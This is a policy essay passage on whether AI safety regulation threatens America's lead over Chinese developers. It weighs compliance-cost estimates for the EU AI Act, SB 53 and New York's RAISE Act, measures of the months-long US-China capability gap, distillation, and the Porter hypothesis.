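The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted the EU AI Act to be stricter, estimated the cost of the European Parliament's proposed duties in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023). The estimate was 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a model that cost $100 million. The analysis appeared while the EU was still negotiating the Act, so it doesn't cover the final text or the code of practice.

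Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the Commerce Department expected a proposed federal reporting rule for advanced models to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if it covered 15 companies, the most the department expected. Trade groups said this was far too low. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

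AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic*, a critical article from a free-market think tank, uses the same method to estimate that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. The higher figure would cost about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage an official Californian study used for lawyers, or $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the contract rate Rinehart found for one kind of engineer. A large frontier developer in New York has revenue above $500 million, so even the higher cost is at most about 0.2% of its revenue.

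A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, and the developers of the chatbots in the first exercise were among the companies the rule was likely to cover. Rinehart calls all such estimates, including the official ones, "heroic". He cites a federal review that found one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

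Counting hours of paperwork also leaves out the expensive part of safety work, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting weights from thieves. Large developers already do much of that, so a law adds costs only where it requires more than they would have done anyway. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged even the most intensive European requirements mostly feasible for big companies. Feasible requirements can still be expensive, however.

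According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office estimated that complying with the AI Act costs roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards for a high-risk system, such as recruitment software. That estimate is of little use for judging the cost for frontier models.

If these estimates are roughly right, the $20 million in the example is far too high for a disclosure law. At $1.34 million a year, the foreign company would comply to keep its $12 million. Low compliance costs therefore weaken the second premise as well as the third, because they give foreign developers less reason to leave.

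There is less evidence about delay. No developer appears to have blamed a late frontier model on SB 53 or on the EU's duties on models, and the best-known late launches in Europe had more to do with competition and data protection law. In the clearest recent report of government rules delaying a model, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* says that the Chinese company Zhipu AI has pushed back its releases because tighter American export rules left it with fewer advanced chips.

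### The American lead in months

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models three to nine months behind American ones. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind, while DeepSeek itself conceded three to six, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate of six to seven months on Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

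In July, it seemed to some people that America's AI lead had vanished. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). David Sacks argued that the United States should not let excessive regulation slow it down, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. A week after the launch, Semafor found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best models at finding security flaws and needed many more tokens than its American counterparts.

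Two comparisons from the autumn give very different pictures of the US lead over China. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, because DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's scored 83.4 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Tom's Hardware, using another index, gives Anthropic's best model 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months. Percentages like these don't convert into time. Scores also tend to bunch together as models approach full marks, so models 3% apart on an easy test can be much further apart on a hard one. Six or seven months seems a reasonable middle estimate, but it is quite uncertain in both directions.

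A three-month delay is large compared with a lead of that size. On Epoch AI's measured trend, the best models gain about 14 index points a year, or 3.5 points in three months. The open-weight gap since January is eight points, or four months. The delay would reduce that gap by less than half if measured in points but by three-quarters if measured in months, so the conversion between points and months is rough.

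But a delay to public release doesn't stop a laboratory from building its next model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also argues that Chinese developers depend on American releases. They train on the output of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already paid to test. The article accepts an estimate that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which alone should put them 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. If American companies held back their models for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the true gap might hardly change.

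Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to block distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data taken by 90% to 99%. If those defences keep working, Chinese developers lose less from a delay in American releases, but they should also fall further behind. A three-month delay would use up less than a quarter of a 13-month lead, so the lead looks likely to survive a short delay whether or not distillation continues. The weak point in this argument is the estimate of how much distillation helps, which relies on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek ran on an early model. ChinaTalk also finds that direct limits on computing power or research methods would take away a sizeable part of the lead, though probably not all of it.

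### The Porter hypothesis

Some defenders of regulation argue that strict rules need not be a burden. The Harvard business professor Michael Porter argued in 1991 that well-designed environmental rules can push companies into innovations that repay the cost of complying, and sometimes more. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and Claas van der Linde (1995) reasoned that pollution is often wasted material, and that managers overlook ways to save it until a regulator makes them look. They wanted rules that set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it. They also thought a country gained most when it adopted rules that other countries would later require.

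Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same issue of the journal that companies would not need a law to make them cut pollution if doing so saved money. Porter's examples of companies that had profited could not show that such profits were typical.

Later researchers distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that regulation prompts some innovation, from a strong version, that this innovation leaves companies better off overall. The weak version has reasonable support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but did not produce more patents. The strong version has less support. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson estimated in 2012 that stricter air-quality rules had lowered productivity at polluting American factories by about 2.6%. There are exceptions. Eli Berman and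 Linda Bui, for example, found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive while local air rules tightened.

Honda's low-emission engine is a popular but doubtful example of the strong version, because of the oil crisis and Japan's own planned limits. The nearest thing to a test in AI is the American restriction on chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* credits DeepSeek with getting unusually good results from few chips. That fits the weak version, but Chinese developers are still months behind, which does not fit the strong version. The comparison is loose, since the US government designed the restriction to hold Chinese developers back, and safety rules are not designed to do that.

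A testing duty could still help a developer in ways that resemble Porter's argument. A bank might pay more for a model that outsiders had examined, and tests might reveal faults before a customer found them. But a legislature shouldn't count on the Porter hypothesis to protect a domestic lead, because a market-access rule would apply the same duty to foreign developers that stayed in the market, and they could benefit too.

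### The best case for each side

Opponents of regulation have a stronger case against rules that slow releases or internal use than against disclosure laws. American developers would have to obey such rules because they can't give up their home market. Chinese developers could avoid them by staying out of the American market or publishing their weights, and some would fall below the computing threshold anyway. The American lead is only six or seven months, so even a short delay could matter. American companies also now use AI to speed up work on their next models, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, so losing one month early could put them more than a month behind later.

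Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants the industry to slow down, accepts part of the claim. Qian quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow some slowing, and nobody had a clear answer. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites China against every rule regardless of the size of the lead, but it doesn't answer an opponent who gives a figure for the lead and shows that a particular rule would slow democracies by more than that.

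Defenders have their strongest argument in the laws that legislatures have actually passed. SB 53 and its counterparts set no waiting period. The published estimates of compliance costs are poor, but even the critics' figures come to a fraction of a percent of a large developer's revenue. A cost that small can't plausibly eliminate a lead of several months, even if every Chinese developer avoids paying it. This argument works against all four versions of the objection, including the two that market access handles badly, and it doesn't depend on California being able to collect fines from developers in China.

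The defenders have a much stronger case on disclosure, incident reports and yearly audits, but the opponents have the stronger case on a compulsory delay that applies to releases anywhere in the world, unless ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese developers lose when American models arrive late. A legislature that wants a waiting period could apply it only to releases in its own market. Its developers would compete on equal terms abroad, but its residents would get new models last, and a dangerous model released in Brazil could still harm them.
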